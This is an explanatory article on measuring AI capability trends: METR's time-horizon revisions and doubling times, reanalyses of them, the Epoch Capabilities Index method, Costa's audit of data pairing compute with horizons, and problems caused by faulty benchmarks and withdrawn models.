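The estimates for the two oldest models fell and those for the others rose, which makes the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises annual growth from 10-fold to 17-fold.

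The change in scale is large enough to explain the faster trend since 2023. A straight line through the seven pairs on a logarithmic scale has a slope of 1.26, so a tenfold gap between two models on the old tasks becomes an 18-fold gap on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

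The new software probably matters less. On the original tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, but three models showed almost no difference when METR ran the new tasks on both systems. The switch can't explain the 35% fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR tested it on the new tasks with Vivaria before the model became unavailable.

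METR reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 under both versions. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimate is reliable, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their original horizons in both trends. Those models are at the start of the series, so if the new tasks lowered their horizons as they did GPT-4's, the revised long-run trend would be steeper too.

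### Few long tasks to constrain the estimate

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method had penalised steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined how other modelling choices affect the results, focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

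| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

The second row is surprising because removing a few failures on very short tasks shortens the model's 50% horizon, though it nearly doubles the 80% horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours whose results could lower it.

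The estimate for private tasks is lower almost entirely because it excludes RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three tasks that its predecessor had failed at least half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Either way, a few tasks can move the estimate by several hours.

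METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are likely to rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To adjust for this, METR adds more noise to the task lengths, measures the effect and extrapolates back to zero noise, so the result is very uncertain.

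All these figures are within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra (2026) gives for the model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though the lowest is right at the edge. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the revised task set "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The series also had gaps, and in August 2026 METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. METR advises against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

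### Outside reanalyses and another revision

METR publishes its analysis code and results for both versions, but it keeps about 85% of the tasks private. Outsiders can therefore reanalyse the time horizons but can't rerun most of the tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to test whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the horizons probably exaggerate progress in those years relative to later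 ones. The horizon didn't grow more slowly afterwards. It doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later.

A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

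As with training compute, only an error that changes over the series affects the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, for example, it would underestimate the length of the long tasks and the trend would be too flat. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

METR revised its evaluations again in November 2026. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. Those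 from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though the staff considered none of them useful. Such ratings are hard to combine with the older pass-or-fail results and could change with different raters.

Newsroom America also gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven. METR later reported a doubling time of 131 days, or just over four months, for models since 2023, so the article probably attached a newer rate to the older chart.

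### Joining overlapping benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who rated models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

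This connects models that have no benchmark in common. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks and the easier one has a difficulty of zero.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | Not tested | 73% |

The older model's score of 88% on the easy benchmark implies a capability of 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The newer model's 73% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The method can then predict that the newer model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

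Only the older model has scores on both benchmarks, so an error in its score on the hard benchmark affects the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and the newer model's capability. If a poor prompt lowered that score, and the older model would otherwise have scored 50%, the corrected estimates would be 2 for the hard benchmark's difficulty and 3 for the newer model's capability. This correction would halve the newer model's lead, even though its own score would not change.

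Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so each model links several benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its α to 1. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with a consistent setup. For scores from other sources, the scaffold usually differed between models, even on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues' code is public, so others can repeat the fit with a different selection of scores.

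When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the benchmark is clearly hard, but the scores can't be used to determine how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Later results can therefore change ratings that users of the index have already quoted.

The method can also predict time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula is horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives the horizon in minutes.

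| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | METR, original | METR, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The two series agree well given how different their methods are, although some of these models may have been used to fit the line. They differ most on the Claude models, which METR rates higher. One likely reason is that METR tests mainly software work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on coding and worse on images than their overall ratings predict.

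Frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). In the text, Ho and colleagues convert this to a horizon that doubles about every five months, but their formula and footnote both give four months.

### Seven systems with both compute and a horizon

A history of AI performance against compute requires figures for both from the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capabilities from such a history but found too few models with both figures. Costa instead audited the public evidence on 62 selected systems as of 12 August 2026, using METR's revised time horizons and compute figures mostly from Epoch AI.

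| Evidence available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and METR horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| METR horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A forecaster can still fit a trend to the seven complete cases, but they come from a narrow period and a few developers. Leaving out the other systems also assumes that disclosure is unrelated to performance, which is a poor assumption when the newest and strongest closed models lack compute figures. Filling the gaps with outside estimates doesn't help if those estimates are based on test scores.

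The audit's numbers describe only the systems Costa selected, not frontier models in general. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast, which probably explains why 26 of the 27 closed systems have a METR horizon. Costa also lists four systems from before the cut-off that are missing from the sample.

The open-weight systems all lack horizons, apparently because the revised series leaves them out. METR published horizons in 2025 for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. Adding these original horizons would probably raise the number of complete cases above seven, but it would also mix two scales.

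Costa measured how far those scales differ. For seven systems with both horizons, the slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This is slightly below the 1.26 from METR's January table, possibly because METR's March correction had reduced the horizons of recent models. The calculation ignores the error in the original horizons.

With seven systems, such a comparison can reliably detect only a stretch or squeeze of about 25% or more. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems tested on both versions, more than twice as many as METR re-estimated in its revision. A 10% error in the slope would change the apparent growth rate by the same proportion, so a revision could noticeably alter a trend without the comparison reliably detecting it.

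The scale used for the scores can matter even more. Costa also compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the gaps between models were about the same on both tests. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps on MMLU-Pro were about twice as large.

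Of the 71 benchmark results and other quantitative findings in the audit, 52 came from METR's revised series. A flaw in METR's tasks or scaffold would affect all 52, so they are not independent checks on progress. Costa published the data tables, source list and scripts, so others can add systems and repeat the calculations.

### Faulty questions and withdrawn models

Benchmark makers often discover mistakes after models have been tested. In the first revision of its task suite, METR removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks. Most of these had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work, and 26 had a new estimate of how long the task takes a human. METR could correct old results from saved runs if only the scoring or the time estimate was wrong, but it would have to test the old models again if the instructions were wrong.

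Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter most for the best models. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model that answers 98% of the questions correctly scores only 93%. With α set to 1, the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would underestimate that model's capability by 1.3 units, or more than two years of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. For a model that answers 50% correctly, the underestimate would be only 0.1 units. The index averages over several benchmarks, which reduces the error, but a faulty benchmark still tends to make progress look slower as models approach the top score.

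Outsiders cannot retest a closed model once its developer withdraws it. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models became unavailable. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible, but only if Anthropic runs them or grants access.

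Published results can also disappear. In July 2025 Meta closed Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and collected benchmark scores in public tables. Copies of the data on Hugging Face preserve the scores that researchers reported, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the prompts used or regrade the answers.

This is less of a problem for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can retest them. *Prescriptive Scaling*, a 2026 study, ran new tests on about 2,000 model checkpoints and released the results, so its comparisons don't depend only on scores reported by others. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly as benchmarks change. Because the models would stay the same, researchers would know that a shift in their scores came from a change in the test, and could estimate the size of its effect.
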